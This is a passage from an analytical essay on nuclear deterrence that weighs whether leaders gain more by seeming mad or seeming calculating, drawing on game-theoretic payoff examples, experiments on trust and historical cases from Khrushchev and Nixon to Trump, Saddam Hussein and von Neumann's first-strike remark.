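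More recent mathematical models give the strategy some support. In a model by Little and Zeitzoff that McManus describes, people's preferences evolve over generations. Those who turn down poor offers even when fighting would be worse for them may come to predominate, because others learn to offer them more. Acharya and Grillo model a negotiation in which one side might be crazy, meaning that it makes unreasonable offers and always picks the most aggressive option. They find that a sane leader can sometimes gain by acting crazy. McManus warns that both results depend on narrow definitions of madness and particular assumptions about how the bargaining works.

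Ellsberg told McManus that he had meant to warn Americans about how their enemies might behave. He was not recommending the strategy to his own government, and wrote in his memoirs that he had never thought it "remotely advisable under any circumstances". Richard Nixon, who later gave the madman theory its name, viewed it more favourably.

### Advice to US Strategic Command

After the Cold War, the US military's Strategic Advisory Group took up the idea in *Essentials of Post-Cold War Deterrence* (1995), which considered how to deter countries other than the former Soviet Union from using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. According to Nukestrat's *SAG Study*, the work began in 1993, when the general in charge of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, asked what would make a credible threat to a regional power. When the paper became public in 1998, a spokesman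 for the command said a contractor had prepared it (Government Executive, 1998), so it is better evidence of what nuclear advisers were thinking than of official policy.

The advisers recommended being vague about how the United States would respond to an attack. They thought that "it hurts to portray ourselves as too fully rational and cool-headed" and that it could help if some elements seemed out of control. They wanted every adversary to believe that the country might become "irrational and vindictive" if someone attacked its vital interests.

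They also insisted that the enemy should know exactly which acts the United States wanted to prevent, and that he should always see a "door to salvation" if he changed course. His fear should be strong, but not strong enough to paralyse him. Offering a way out is hard to combine with the advice about seeming vindictive, because a vindictive person may keep punishing an enemy who has given in.

The paper's historical examples fit a reputation for calculation at least as well as one for madness. The advisers argue that Hitler didn't use chemical weapons against Soviet soldiers because Roosevelt and Churchill had promised to retaliate in kind, and Allied bombers were already reaching German industry. Hitler could believe that promise without thinking either leader mad. In January 1991, President George H. W. Bush warned Saddam Hussein that Iraq would pay "a terrible price" for using such weapons.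 When reporters asked whether he might respond with weapons of mass destruction, Bush said it was better never to reveal what one might be considering. This was Ellsberg's third remedy rather than his fourth, because it made Saddam unsure of what the United States would find worthwhile.

The advisers' stronger point was about the enemy's state of mind. The attacker in the island example stays at home because he multiplies losses by probabilities, and real leaders may not. The advisers replied that deterrence had never depended on rational enemies, since it had worked on Stalin, whom they considered hardly rational. They thought threats should work on an enemy's emotions as well as his reason. This is a reason to make threats frightening, which a calculating defender can also do.

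### The trouble with a madman's promises

A defender who might do anything might also strike an enemy who has complied, so her threats lack assurance.

Suppose the attacker still thinks the seemingly mad defender is 30% likely to retaliate if he takes the island, but now also thinks there is some chance, q, that she will strike him even if he stays at home. He loses 30 if she strikes him, whether or not he has attacked. On average, he loses 2 if he attacks, as before, and 30q if he stays at home. He therefore attacks if q is above one in fifteen, or about 7%.

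In general, she deters him only if

p > 25% + 0.75q

If he thinks she is 20% likely to strike him without cause, the chance of retaliation has to be above 40% to deter him. And if she is equally likely to strike whatever he does, no amount of madness will deter him, because taking the island doesn't increase his risk.

Ellsberg's unpredictable blackmailer has to seem erratic toward victims who refuse but dependable toward those who agree. If victims think he is 1% likely to do anything, including start a war, they must also expect the same risk after he gets what he asked for, so giving in makes them no safer.

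Baliga makes the same objection in Kellogg Insight. He compares a mad leader to an employer who pays at random, so that staff have no reason to work. To succeed, a madman has to do something crazy when others defy him and be accommodating when they don't, but then, Baliga says, "he's no longer mad". Baliga adds that North Korea has noticed Muammar Gaddafi was killed after ending Libya's nuclear programme. If North Korea's leaders conclude that giving up their weapons wouldn't save them, American threats give them less reason to disarm.

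Baliga cites Schelling to support consistency, while supporters of the madman strategy cite him to support seeming irrational. Schelling's two points are compatible. The enemy should be able to predict that he will be safe if he complies, but the defender may gain if the enemy can't be sure she would avoid a ruinous war.

McManus offers a way to keep the advantages of madness while avoiding most of this trouble. She distinguishes between leaders who seem to calculate, but with extreme preferences, and leaders who don't seem to weigh consequences at all. She also distinguishes madness about one issue from madness about everything. The examples below are hypothetical.

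| | Mad about one issue | Mad about everything |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs consequences, but has extreme preferences | Would accept almost any loss to keep one island | Would accept almost any loss in any dispute |
| Doesn't weigh consequences | Loses all self-control when someone insults the flag | Might do anything at any time |

McManus argues that leaders do best when others think they have extreme preferences about only one issue and that issue is the one being bargained over. The island example suggests why. Suppose everyone knows that the defender values the island at 100 and is otherwise ordinary. If it is attacked, she will certainly retaliate at a cost of 40, but an attacker who leaves it alone has no reason to fear her. If she cared that much about everything, he might expect another quarrel next month, so giving way on the island would gain him little.

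On this account, a leader with the most useful kind of madness calculates in the ordinary way but has one unusual value. An enemy could predict the same behaviour whether it called this leader mad or calculating.

### Threats that leave something to chance

A defender with ordinary values can still deter an enemy by raising the risk of a war she would never choose to start. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance", and compared it to two mountaineers chained together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to push the other over, because both would fall. But one can accept some risk of slipping, and step closer to the edge or dance on loose gravel until the other gives in.

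Suppose the attacker has landed on the island, and the defender would still lose 40 by retaliating fully. She surrounds the island with warships. As long as he stays, there is a 30% chance that a collision or a nervous captain will start a war that neither leader ordered, in which she would lose 40 and he would lose 30. If he leaves, she sends the ships home and the danger ends.

Staying now gives him an average loss of 2, so he does better to leave. If he stays anyway, she has a 30% chance of losing 40 and a 70% chance of losing 20, an average loss of 26. Compared with giving up the island, she therefore loses 6 more on average if the blockade fails and 20 less if it works. The blockade is worth trying if she thinks there is at least a 23% chance he will leave. With full retaliation, she would lose 20 more than by giving up the island, so he would never believe she would order it.

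This lets her threaten a war that would be irrational to start, without seeming mad. The attacker can assume she has weighed everything carefully, because the risk is worthwhile for her. The threat also comes with assurance, since the danger depends on the ships rather than her character, and she can send them home. A madman can't remove the danger this way because it comes from his temper.

The example assumes that the attacker has time to leave before anything goes wrong, but disaster can follow from the very first risky step. The attacker can also take risks of his own, and the two leaders may keep raising the danger until the one who cares less about the island gives up. Such a contest favours the more resolute leader, who isn't necessarily the more calculating one.

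Robert Powell raised a deeper objection. If leaders stay in control of their forces, a collision at sea doesn't start a war unless someone decides to escalate. The calculating defender won't, because she would lose 40 in a war and the island is worth only 20 to her. The attacker can work this out, so he should put the chance of war close to zero, and the blockade won't frighten him.

Pauly and McDermott answer Powell in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023). They agree that leaders almost always keep the final choice, including in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. During that crisis, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, Soviet forces shot down another over Cuba without Moscow's permission, and several warnings of missiles proved false, but none of these events forced either leader to go to war. Pauly and McDermott argue that the danger came partly from how the leaders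 might have reacted. Someone who is frightened, humiliated or seeking revenge may make a choice he would otherwise reject.

They attribute this risk to leaders, who may overreact to accidents, lose control of their emotions, or fail to control other people and then misread what the enemy's people have done. Neither side can be sure how the other's leader will feel, so both have reason to fear escalating.

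If Pauly and McDermott are right, a calculating defender can make such threats only because her enemy doubts that she would stay calculating in the middle of a battle. That makes her more like the madman, but her enemy only has to think that she has ordinary human feelings and might act on them after losing a ship. Pauly and McDermott treat their argument as distinct from the madman theory. Their argument also limits how calculating a leader should want to seem, because the enemy would know that a perfect calculator would be unmoved by the loss of a ship.

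### How calculation looks to a friend

Now suppose the island belongs to an ally who is counting on the defender to protect it. The ally knows that she calculates and that she would lose 40 by retaliating, so he expects her to abandon him. The Strategic Advisory Group likewise thought that threats to defend one's own homeland are inherently more believable than threats on behalf of others. A reputation for calculation can make a leader's allies nervous for the same reason it sometimes fails to deter her enemies, which is that both expect her not to retaliate when she would lose by it.

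*Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) gives a theory of why people prefer friends who don't calculate. A person can look at how much he would sacrifice by helping before he decides whether to help. If he looks, he will help when the sacrifice is small and desert his partner when it is large. A partner who would suffer badly from being deserted does better to stick with someone who helps without looking. So helping without looking can benefit a person, even though he will sometimes help when it isn't worth his while.

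*Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) tested this in two experiments in which people could pay to cooperate. In one, participants chose whether to find out the exact cost before deciding. In the other, the researchers timed their decisions. People were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could see how they had decided. Observers trusted the uncalculating cooperators more, and those cooperators were in fact more trustworthy.

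Later evidence is mixed. A finding from Jordan and colleagues failed to replicate in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024), according to FORRT's record of replications, *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*. The 2024 study repeated one finding from each of 26 papers and succeeded with 14. Jordan and colleagues reported several findings, so one failure doesn't settle the matter.

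A larger study supports part of the idea. Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, recruited about 13,000 people in Britain for five experiments. In the first, participants read about someone who had trusted a partner with 10 pence and got nothing back. Helping the victim would cost participants between 0 and 10 pence of their own money, and they could check the exact cost before deciding whether to help. An observer then chose how much money to entrust to them. The researchers tripled that sum, and the participants decided what share to return.

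When observers could see whether helpers had checked, 69% of helpers checked, compared with 78% when observers couldn't. Helpers who hadn't checked returned 49% of the money on average, and those who had checked returned 44%, so not checking was a real but weak sign of trustworthiness. Observers entrusted only slightly more of their money to helpers who hadn't checked (63%) than to those who had (61%), a difference that could be due to chance. Among the observers who best understood the instructions, the gap was wider, at 68% to 63%.

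Deterrence involves punishing people, and the pattern for punishment was different. In another experiment, participants could pay to take money from the cheat. They again checked the cost less often when others could see, but observers didn't trust them more for not checking. On average, observers entrusted slightly more money to punishers who had checked, though this too could be chance. A leader who weighs the consequences before retaliating may therefore not lose much trust, even if doing the same before helping a friend does some damage. Retaliating on behalf of an ally is both help and punishment, and games played for pennies can't show which the ally would see it as.

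Among people who decided not to punish the cheat, those who hadn't checked the cost were more trustworthy than those who had. They may have been unwilling to hurt anyone, while the others may have held back because of the cost. An enemy who has complied with a threat would like to know which kind of person he is dealing with. A calculating defender spares him because an attack wouldn't be worthwhile, so the enemy has to wonder whether that will change by next year.

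## Does the record favour leaders who seem calculating or leaders who seem mad?

During the Cold War, American officials worked hard to find out whether Soviet leaders were calculating. In the CIA's *Differences in Temperament Among Soviet Leaders*, analysts assessed each top leader and tried to infer his leanings from his approach to policy between 1945 and 1957.

McManus recounts that John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, told a meeting of the National Security Council on 28 June 1956 that Nikita Khrushchev was "not a coldly calculating person, but rather one who reacted emotionally". Dulles added that Khrushchev was drunk much of the time and likely to do irrational things, whereas earlier Soviet leaders had mostly been "the chess-playing type".

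Although Dulles didn't name Stalin, he must have been including him, because Stalin had ruled the Soviet Union for most of its history. But four decades later, the Strategic Advisory Group considered Stalin hardly rational. American advisers couldn't agree on whether Stalin was calculating, so a leader can't count on his enemies to see him as he would like.

It is hard to find a policy that followed from Dulles's remark. At the same meeting he presented a plan for exchanges of visitors with the Soviet Union, but it would have made as much sense under a calculating Soviet leader. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 289th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1956), he hoped that Soviet citizens who learned about American life would press their government for similar rights, leaving it with less energy and money to use against the West.

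Khrushchev's reputation kept changing. After he wrecked a summit in 1960, Time's article *The Cold War* complained that the West had first dismissed him as a "bumbling boozer" and then mistaken him for a reasonable man with a quick temper. Its headline called his latest attack on President Eisenhower a "Calculated Thrust".

### Khrushchev's threats over Berlin

Seitz and Talmadge (2020), in *The Predictable Hazards of Unpredictability*, argue that the madman strategy usually fails, for three reasons. The enemy may miss or misunderstand the threat, which they call the signalling problem. The threat may also lack credibility, or the madman may be unable to give assurance.

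Khrushchev had trouble with both signalling and credibility over West Berlin, a capitalist enclave inside communist East Germany. In November 1958 he gave the United States, Britain and France six months to agree to a peace treaty with East Germany and turn West Berlin into a "free city". He said he would end their access to the city if they refused, and he threatened war. He also moved medium-range missiles to bases near Berlin, but American intelligence largely missed the deployment and learned its full extent only much later.

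Khrushchev's temper was easier to notice. He shouted, drank and threatened nuclear war over dinner. The British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, called him "a madman like Hitler capable of anything". After a visit to Moscow in early 1959, the British ambassador there, Patrick Reilly, worried that firmness over Berlin might provoke a "wild emotional reaction". The British government wanted to recognise East Germany and negotiate a new agreement on access.

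The Americans were more sceptical. A State Department report of March 1959 argued that Khrushchev's mood swings were deliberate. Richard Nixon, then vice-president, met him in Moscow that July, watched him pound the table and turn red, and decided it was an act.

Eisenhower refused to give way. In September 1959 Khrushchev dropped his deadline and agreed to a summit with him. Western troops stayed in Berlin.

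Seitz and Talmadge think the threat failed because nobody could believe that Khrushchev would deliberately start a nuclear war over Berlin, especially since the United States had far more nuclear weapons. McManus finds more fear in the records. Pentagon officials thought in November 1958 that Soviet military action was likely, and Eisenhower helped plan for war. In her account, the Americans took the danger seriously but thought that backing down would gravely damage their reputation.

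The same threat could move Britain but not the United States. Suppose both governments saw a 20% chance of war if they stood firm, and each would lose 100 in a war. Each would then lose 20 on average by standing firm. If Britain would lose 10 by giving up Berlin and the United States would lose 40, Britain should concede and the United States shouldn't. The Americans also thought war less likely than the British did, which made it easier for them to refuse.

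If Seitz and Talmadge are right, Khrushchev needed to seem madder, but if McManus is right, he needed a less determined opponent.

In 1961 Khrushchev tried again with John F. Kennedy, whom he thought young and inexperienced enough to bully. He threatened to wipe out West Germany and told one of Kennedy's advisers that Kennedy would be the last American president if he started a war. At their meeting in Vienna in June, Kennedy said that a nuclear exchange would kill 70 million people in ten minutes. Kennedy recalled that Khrushchev "just looked at me as if to say, 'So what?'"

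Khrushchev could hardly have seemed more indifferent to the harm a war would do, but this only made Kennedy more determined. Khrushchev then ordered a test of the largest nuclear bomb ever built. The physicist Andrei Sakharov opposed testing, the preparations took time, and the bomb didn't go off until late October. By then Khrushchev had given up on taking West Berlin and settled for walling it off.

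A reputation for staying calm may make a leader's rare outbursts more convincing. Seanon Wong, whose research on the Berlin crisis McManus cites, argues that anger can affect bargaining when it comes from a usually stoic leader. Khrushchev might therefore have frightened people more if he had shouted less often.

### Nixon's secret nuclear alert

Nixon had seen through Khrushchev's performance in 1959, but a decade later he tried one of his own. In 1968 he told his aide H. R. Haldeman that he wanted the North Vietnamese to think he "might do anything to stop the war". His staff would spread the word that he was obsessed with communism, that they couldn't restrain him when he was angry, and that he had his hand on the nuclear button. He expected the North Vietnamese leader, Ho Chi Minh, to be in Paris begging for peace within two days.

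In October 1969, President Nixon secretly put some American nuclear forces on alert, hoping to alarm the Soviet Union into pushing North Vietnam to negotiate. For this to work, the Soviet leaders had to notice the alert, connect it with Vietnam, believe that Nixon might use the weapons, and then persuade their ally to make concessions. Even if each step had a 70% chance of success once the previous one had worked, the plan would have had only about a one in four chance of succeeding.

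The plan seems to have failed at the second step. In later interviews, Soviet policymakers said they had noticed changes in American forces around the world but had no idea what the changes were for. Seitz and Talmadge blame the secrecy. Nixon knew that the American public and American allies would object, so he picked forces that they wouldn't notice. These weren't the forces most relevant to an attack on Vietnam. The Soviet Union didn't change its policy, and the war went on.

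The alert was dangerous all the same. Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, had to relax some of its peacetime safety rules, and a B-52 carrying nuclear weapons came close to an accident. In Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance", the enemy knows how to end the risk, but Nixon did not tell the Soviet leaders how they could end this one.

They might not have believed Nixon even if they had understood. "Mr. Nixon used to exaggerate his intentions regularly," one Soviet official said, adding that he did it with alerts and leaks. Nixon's reputation as a shrewd, calculating politician hurt him here, because it gave his enemies reason to treat anything wild he did as a tactic.

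Allies can also weaken a threat by objecting to it openly. After China entered the Korean War in 1950, President Truman said publicly that he hadn't ruled out nuclear weapons. Four days later the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, arrived in Washington to talk him out of using them, and Truman eventually promised to consult Britain first. The State Department found the visit humiliating. It also refused to let Curtis LeMay, the general in charge of the nuclear bombers, visit Korea, because it thought the trip would be too provocative.

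### Trump, North Korea and Iran

President Trump had fewer such difficulties, because he had seemed unpredictable for years and didn't hide his threats. In 2017 he threatened North Korea with "fire and fury" and told the United Nations that he might "totally destroy" the country. He seemed to enjoy the reputation this gave him. At a dinner in March 2018 he said he might talk to the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, and joked that the risk of dealing with a madman was "his problem, not mine".

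Other members of Trump's government made the threats harder to believe. The defence secretary, James Mattis, said on a visit to Seoul that the American goal "is not war", and the secretary of state, Rex Tillerson, said there was no imminent threat of one. In 2018 Trump met Kim in Singapore and said they had a "special bond". The shift from a year of threats to a year of compliments made it difficult to tell what he would do or exactly what he wanted.

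Trump later claimed that his aggressive approach had brought North Korea into talks. South Korean diplomats arranged the Singapore summit, and Seitz and Talmadge think the diplomats probably acted because they feared a war. If so, Trump's threats did help to bring about the talks, but they did so by frightening South Korea, a US ally.

The talks didn't produce what Trump wanted. North Korea stopped testing nuclear weapons and intercontinental missiles after 2017, though it may not have needed more tests at the time. It kept its arsenal, went on testing shorter-range missiles, and resumed intercontinental launches in 2022. Seitz and Talmadge suspect that Kim expected any concession to bring further demands, which he would face from a weaker position.

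They also accept that North Korea was never likely to give up weapons it had spent decades developing. Earlier presidents, who had no reputation for wildness, hadn't persuaded it to disarm either. Trump's failure is therefore good evidence that seeming mad gave him no special advantage, but it does little to show that seeming calculating would have worked better.

The assurance problem is clearer with Iran. In May 2018 Trump withdrew from the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme, even though inspectors had certified that Iran was complying. He then imposed heavy sanctions and demanded concessions on Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups abroad. Iran refused and gradually stopped observing the nuclear limits. It had little reason to sign another agreement after being punished despite complying with the first.

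Iran's leaders had mixed evidence about whether Trump would use force. In June 2019 he ordered an attack after Iran shot down an American drone, then called it off at the last minute. He didn't retaliate when someone, probably Iran, struck Saudi oil facilities that September. In January 2020 he had Qassem Soleimani, one of Iran's most important commanders, killed in Iraq. Iran then fired ballistic missiles at bases housing American troops, killing none but injuring dozens.

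The killing surprised people, but Trump's government defended it in terms a calculating leader might use, not as the act of a madman. The secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, said an adversary had to understand that the United States could harm it and was willing to do so. Iran had become less provocative in some ways by late spring 2020, but many observers attributed this to the pandemic and to Iran's troubles at home.

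In Trump's second term, American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026. If Trump's threats were meant to secure an agreement, they failed.

The war by itself doesn't show why Trump's threats failed. If Iran's leaders thought he was bluffing, a more frightening president might have done better. If they thought he would attack no matter what they conceded, it would have taken a more dependable president to persuade them. Other governments now have more reason to believe that Trump will use force, but no more reason to trust him to leave them alone if they comply.

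### When opponents gave way

Seitz and Talmadge conclude that madman behaviour rarely, if ever, succeeds, but they don't examine the strongest counterexample, Adolf Hitler's success in 1938. McManus includes it among four cases in which she tests whether her types of madness have the effects she predicts.

| Leader | How opponents saw him | Predicted effect on his threats | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
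| Hitler, 1938 | Weighed consequences, but had extreme preferences about uniting Germans | Helpful | Britain and France let him take the Sudetenland |
| Khrushchev, 1958–59 | Might react emotionally if defied | Possibly helpful | Britain was ready to concede, but the United States refused |
| Saddam Hussein | Weighed consequences, but had extreme preferences about everything | Harmful | The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 |
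| Muammar Gaddafi | Might act without weighing consequences at any time | Harmful | The United States bombed Libya in 1986 |

Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, a part of Czechoslovakia where most people were German. The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, called him "half mad" in early September 1938, but reported after meeting him that he showed "no signs of insanity". British officials were struck by how little Hitler seemed to mind a war, and Chamberlain was certain that refusing his demand would lead to war.

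Hitler also assured Chamberlain that the Sudetenland was his last territorial ambition in Europe and that he had no wish to rule people who weren't German. Chamberlain repeated this to his colleagues. He may have exaggerated his trust in Hitler to win their approval, but McManus argues that Chamberlain would hardly have bothered unless they cared whether Hitler's ambitions were limited.

The assurance lasted less than six months. In March 1939 German troops occupied Prague, which made it hard to keep believing that Hitler wanted to rule only Germans. Britain then promised to defend Poland, and went to war when he invaded it. Hitler was no less frightening in 1939 than in 1938, but Britain no longer believed that giving way would satisfy him.

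Saddam Hussein is the most useful case for judging whether seeming calculating helps a leader, because British intelligence explicitly described him that way. In November 2002 the Defence Intelligence Staff called him "a judicious political calculator, who is by no means irrational". Four months later, Britain joined the American invasion of Iraq.

The same assessment said that Saddam wanted to expand his power, took risks and had a distorted view of costs and benefits. McManus argues that American officials also thought he would always want more, and that this belief helped convince them he was developing weapons of mass destruction and couldn't be deterred from using them. They were wrong about the weapons. She doesn't claim that his reputation was the only cause of the war, and a country weaker than the United States couldn't have invaded Iraq, whatever it thought of him. But his enemies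 could see him as calculating and still decide that they would never be safe while he was in power.

### Counting madmen

We can't tell from four cases how often a reputation for madness helps, so McManus has also studied the question statistically. McManus reports that such a reputation makes general deterrence, which means keeping other countries from starting a dispute, more likely to fail, and that it rarely helps in crisis bargaining, which begins once they have started one.

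She measures a leader's reputation for madness by counting how often the press describes the leader with words such as "crazy", "insane" and "irrational". Most leaders score zero. Of the rest, she treats the top 15% as having a strong reputation and the others as having a slight one. Saddam has the highest total from 1986 to 2010, followed by Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe. Tony Blair and John Howard, then the prime ministers of Britain and Australia, have slight reputations.

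This is a sensible way to measure a leader's reputation, since enemies react to what they believe about him and not to a medical diagnosis. But newspapers call leaders crazy for many reasons. The highest score for any single year belongs to Abdalá Bucaram, a president of Ecuador nicknamed El Loco, "the madman". Ecuador's congress removed him in 1997 for mental incapacity, after six months of erratic conduct that had little to do with threatening other countries.

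The scores also help to predict which countries sign nonaggression pacts. In a typical year between 1986 and 2010, the estimated chance that two countries would sign one was 0.23%. It rose to 0.29% if one of the leaders had a slight reputation for madness, and to 1.02% if the reputation was strong. The effect was weaker when the countries were far apart or when the threatened country had more allies.

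Frightened neighbours may sign nonaggression pacts with a leader who seems mad because they want a promise of safety, which would mean that a reputation for madness has some power. But the leader may want the pact as much as they do, because few other countries will deal with him. Leaders with strong reputations for madness also signed more defence pacts, and fear is a less obvious reason for those. The promises may also be unreliable. Iraq signed a nonaggression pact with Saudi Arabia in 1989 and invaded Kuwait, on the Saudi border, the next year.

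The madman strategy has more support in experiments than in the historical record. Psychologists have found that anger and emotional inconsistency can win concessions in negotiations. In survey experiments, Joshua Schwartz found that people were sometimes more willing to give way to a foreign leader who seemed mad, but also that seeming mad reduced a leader's support among his own public. Trouble at home may then weaken his threats abroad, if the enemy expects his colleagues or voters to restrain him.

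Most of these experiments leave out what happens after the concession. Someone who gives an angry negotiator a better price, or says in a survey that his country should back down, doesn't have to worry about what the other side will demand next year. A mathematical model by Kydd and McManus includes that worry by letting a country attack even after the other side has met its demand. They find that a country with less to lose in a war can have more trouble getting concessions peacefully, because the other side doubts that it will stop once it gets them.

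### The missing comparison

These studies compare leaders who seem mad with all other leaders, many of whom have no particular reputation for calculating. A leader can score zero for madness because the press thinks he is shrewd, thinks he is dull, or has hardly heard of him. The case for seeming calculating therefore rests largely on the failures of leaders who seemed mad.

Suppose there are 100 leaders. Five seem mad, and enemies challenge 20% of them in a given year. Ten seem calculating, and enemies challenge 15% of those. The other 85 have no reputation for either, and enemies challenge 10% of them. In this example, calculating leaders face more challenges than leaders with no reputation. Comparing the mad leaders with all the rest would hide this, because the result, 20% against about 10.5%, would look like a good reason to seem calculating.

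Conflict can also cause a reputation for madness, rather than result from it. Leaders who have recently started disputes are more likely to be seen as mad. A leader's long quarrel with a neighbour may lead both to newspaper articles calling him crazy and to the next fight. Researchers can allow for past disputes, but they can't observe every grudge that might lead to a new one.

Studying only crises also gives a biased picture, because it leaves out the enemies who were deterred from starting one. Suppose ten countries want to challenge a frightening leader. Eight don't dare, and the other two are so determined that neither backs down. All ten challenge a milder leader, and five of them back down. A study of crises would show the milder leader winning half of his and the frightening leader winning none, even though only two countries end up defying the frightening leader, compared with five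 for the milder one.

McManus's result on general deterrence partly answers this objection, since it concerns whether challenges happen at all, and leaders with a reputation for madness did worse there too. But we can't learn from the number of challenges how many enemies considered one and decided against it. A country may have no challengers because its leader deters them or because nobody wanted to attack it.

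The Soviet leaders whom Dulles compared show why it is hard to judge from the record which reputation deters better. The United States didn't attack the Soviet Union under Stalin, the chess player, or Khrushchev, the hothead, but that may not be evidence that either man's reputation deterred it. At the meeting where he called Khrushchev emotional, Dulles also said, according to the State Department record, that the United States would never take the military offensive against the Soviet Union. If he was right, the United States would not have attacked whatever reputation either leader had.

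## Did von Neumann and Russell mean their talk of war?

In 1956 Dulles could rule out an American attack, but a decade earlier the question was more open. While only the Americans had atomic bombs, von Neumann argued for using them on the Soviet Union. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had gone to prison for opposing the First World War, wanted the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy.

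Each man may have meant what he said, or he may have taken an extreme position to get a milder outcome. A sincere extremist and a tactical one can use the same words, so we need other evidence. Russell left plenty in his many articles and letters, but there is much less for von Neumann.

### A remark in an obituary

The "why not today" remark comes from Blair's obituary of von Neumann, which appeared on 25 February 1957, 17 days after von Neumann died. Blair introduced it with "in 1950 he was remarking", which suggests that von Neumann said it more than once. But Blair didn't say who heard it, or where. The listener could have been a general at a briefing or a guest at one of von Neumann's noisy parties.

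Later writers have repeated the remark without adding evidence for it. Nathanson (2023), in *Three Questions About John von Neumann*, traces it to the obituary and quotes a biographer, Ananyo Bhattacharya, who wrote only that von Neumann "reportedly" said it. American Heritage's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) dates the quotation in *Life* to 1950, which is seven years too early. A quotation from 1950 would be much better evidence, because von Neumann could have objected to it.

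There is better evidence that von Neumann held the view behind the remark than that he used those exact words. Blair wrote that after the Second World War von Neumann urged the United States to build more powerful atomic weapons and use them before the Soviets had their own. Von Neumann thought world government was inevitable but could not come about while Soviet communism dominated half the globe.

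### What von Neumann may have meant

Von Neumann's daughter Marina believed that he acted from conviction. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* quotes, she wrote that he saw totalitarianism as a threat to civilisation, first from the Nazis and then from the Soviet Union, and was committed to fighting it "with whatever weapons lay at hand". He had personal reasons to feel this way, since communists took power in Hungary when he was fifteen and targeted rich families like his. But she was explaining why he devoted so much of his life to military work, and someone could share those feelings without wanting to bomb Moscow immediately.

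Von Neumann may also have made the remark "for sheer effect", as Subramanian suggested in a review of Bhattacharya's biography for The New Republic. Subramanian wrote that von Neumann was fond of provocation, but gave no evidence about the remark itself. The suggestion is plausible for the clock times, since four hours could hardly have mattered to the outcome of a war.

But von Neumann also joked about things he meant. In late 1949, when American scientists were arguing over whether to build a hydrogen bomb, he said the only question was "when do we start calculating?" According to Blair, he then went quietly to Los Alamos, took a desk and started calculating.

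Von Neumann might instead have been posing, to make deterrence look moderate to Americans or to show Moscow that the Air Force had a coldly calculating adviser. No source shows that he intended either.

Both versions of the pose also have practical difficulties. If the remark first appeared in print in 1957, the Soviet leaders could have learned of it in 1950 only through spies or gossip. And an adviser who secretly preferred deterrence would have taken a risk by calling for an attack, because officials might have agreed with him. In *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn’t Occur*, Field (2014) writes that support for striking first was remarkably widespread among people who worked on American policy, and that Presidents Truman and Eisenhower both seriously considered it. The public was less keen, with 15% of Americans wanting to declare war on Russia in July 1950.

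### Did game theory call for a first strike?

Von Neumann would have had a further reason to mean what he said if his own theory favored attacking, and Field argues that it did. He treats the two superpowers as players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to war. The table ranks the outcomes for the United States from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

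| | Soviet Union waits | Soviet Union attacks |
|---|---|---|
| United States waits | 3 | 1 |
| United States attacks | 4 | 2 |

If the Soviet Union waits, the United States gets 4 by attacking and 3 by waiting. If the Soviet Union attacks, the United States gets 2 by attacking and 1 by waiting. The Soviet Union faces the same payoffs, so both attack and get 2, though each would get 3 if both waited.

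Field thinks this reasoning is correct for rational leaders who care only about themselves, if a first strike has some chance of destroying the enemy's forces or its will to retaliate. Since there was no nuclear war, he concludes that real leaders weren't like that. He thinks humans evolved an inhibition against striking first, and points out that in experiments many people cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma even when they play it only once.

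Zagare (2018), in *Explaining the Long Peace*, replies that there is no good evidence that von Neumann saw the Cold War as a prisoner's dilemma. William Poundstone, whose book Field uses as a source, thought it unlikely that anyone explicitly saw it that way around 1950. A prisoner's dilemma also has the same outcome whether the players choose together or one after the other. Moving first therefore brings no advantage, and the game gives no reason to attack at one o'clock rather than five.

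Zagare's main objection is that the table leaves out retaliation. Suppose a country that has waited can still strike back. If the United States attacks, the Soviet Union can either accept defeat, which is worth 1 to it, or fight, which is worth 2. It fights, so the United States gets 2 from its attack instead of 4. Waiting is worth 3, so selfish and rational leaders in both countries wait.

Immediate war is also an equilibrium, because if each country expects the other to attack at once, neither gains by waiting. But Zagare only needs to show that selfish, rational leaders could have kept the peace.

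Field could answer that retaliation might fail. Suppose the Soviet Union would never strike first, and would retaliate with probability r. If we treat the scores as amounts, attacking gives the United States 4 − 2r on average. That is more than the 3 it gets from waiting only if r is below 50%.

Now suppose the Americans also think there is a chance, w, that waiting will end in a later war worth 2 to them. Waiting is then worth 3 − w, and attacking is better if

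w > 2r − 1

Even if retaliation is 75% likely, attacking is better for someone who thinks a later war is more than 50% likely. The argument for a first strike therefore depends on the probabilities of retaliation and of a later war, neither of which follows from game theory.

Blair quotes von Neumann as saying that with the Russians it was "not a question of whether but when", and according to Bhattacharya, he was predicting a devastating nuclear war by 1946. The Soviet Union had no atomic bombs then. Nathanson writes that von Neumann gave up the idea of a first strike once it was obvious that the Soviets could retaliate, and then promoted mutual assured destruction, in which each side deters an attack by being able to destroy the other even after being struck first. We would expect this change from someone who had sincerely weighed the consequences, though it doesn't show that he used a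 formal game to weigh them.

Astral Codex Ten suggests that von Neumann reasoned from his minimax theorem, in which each player assumes that the opponent will gain as much as possible at that player's expense. On that reasoning, he would have expected a Soviet first strike as soon as the Soviets had the bomb. But the theorem applies to games in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, and a nuclear war could leave both countries much worse off.

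### Russell's proposals, 1945 to 1949

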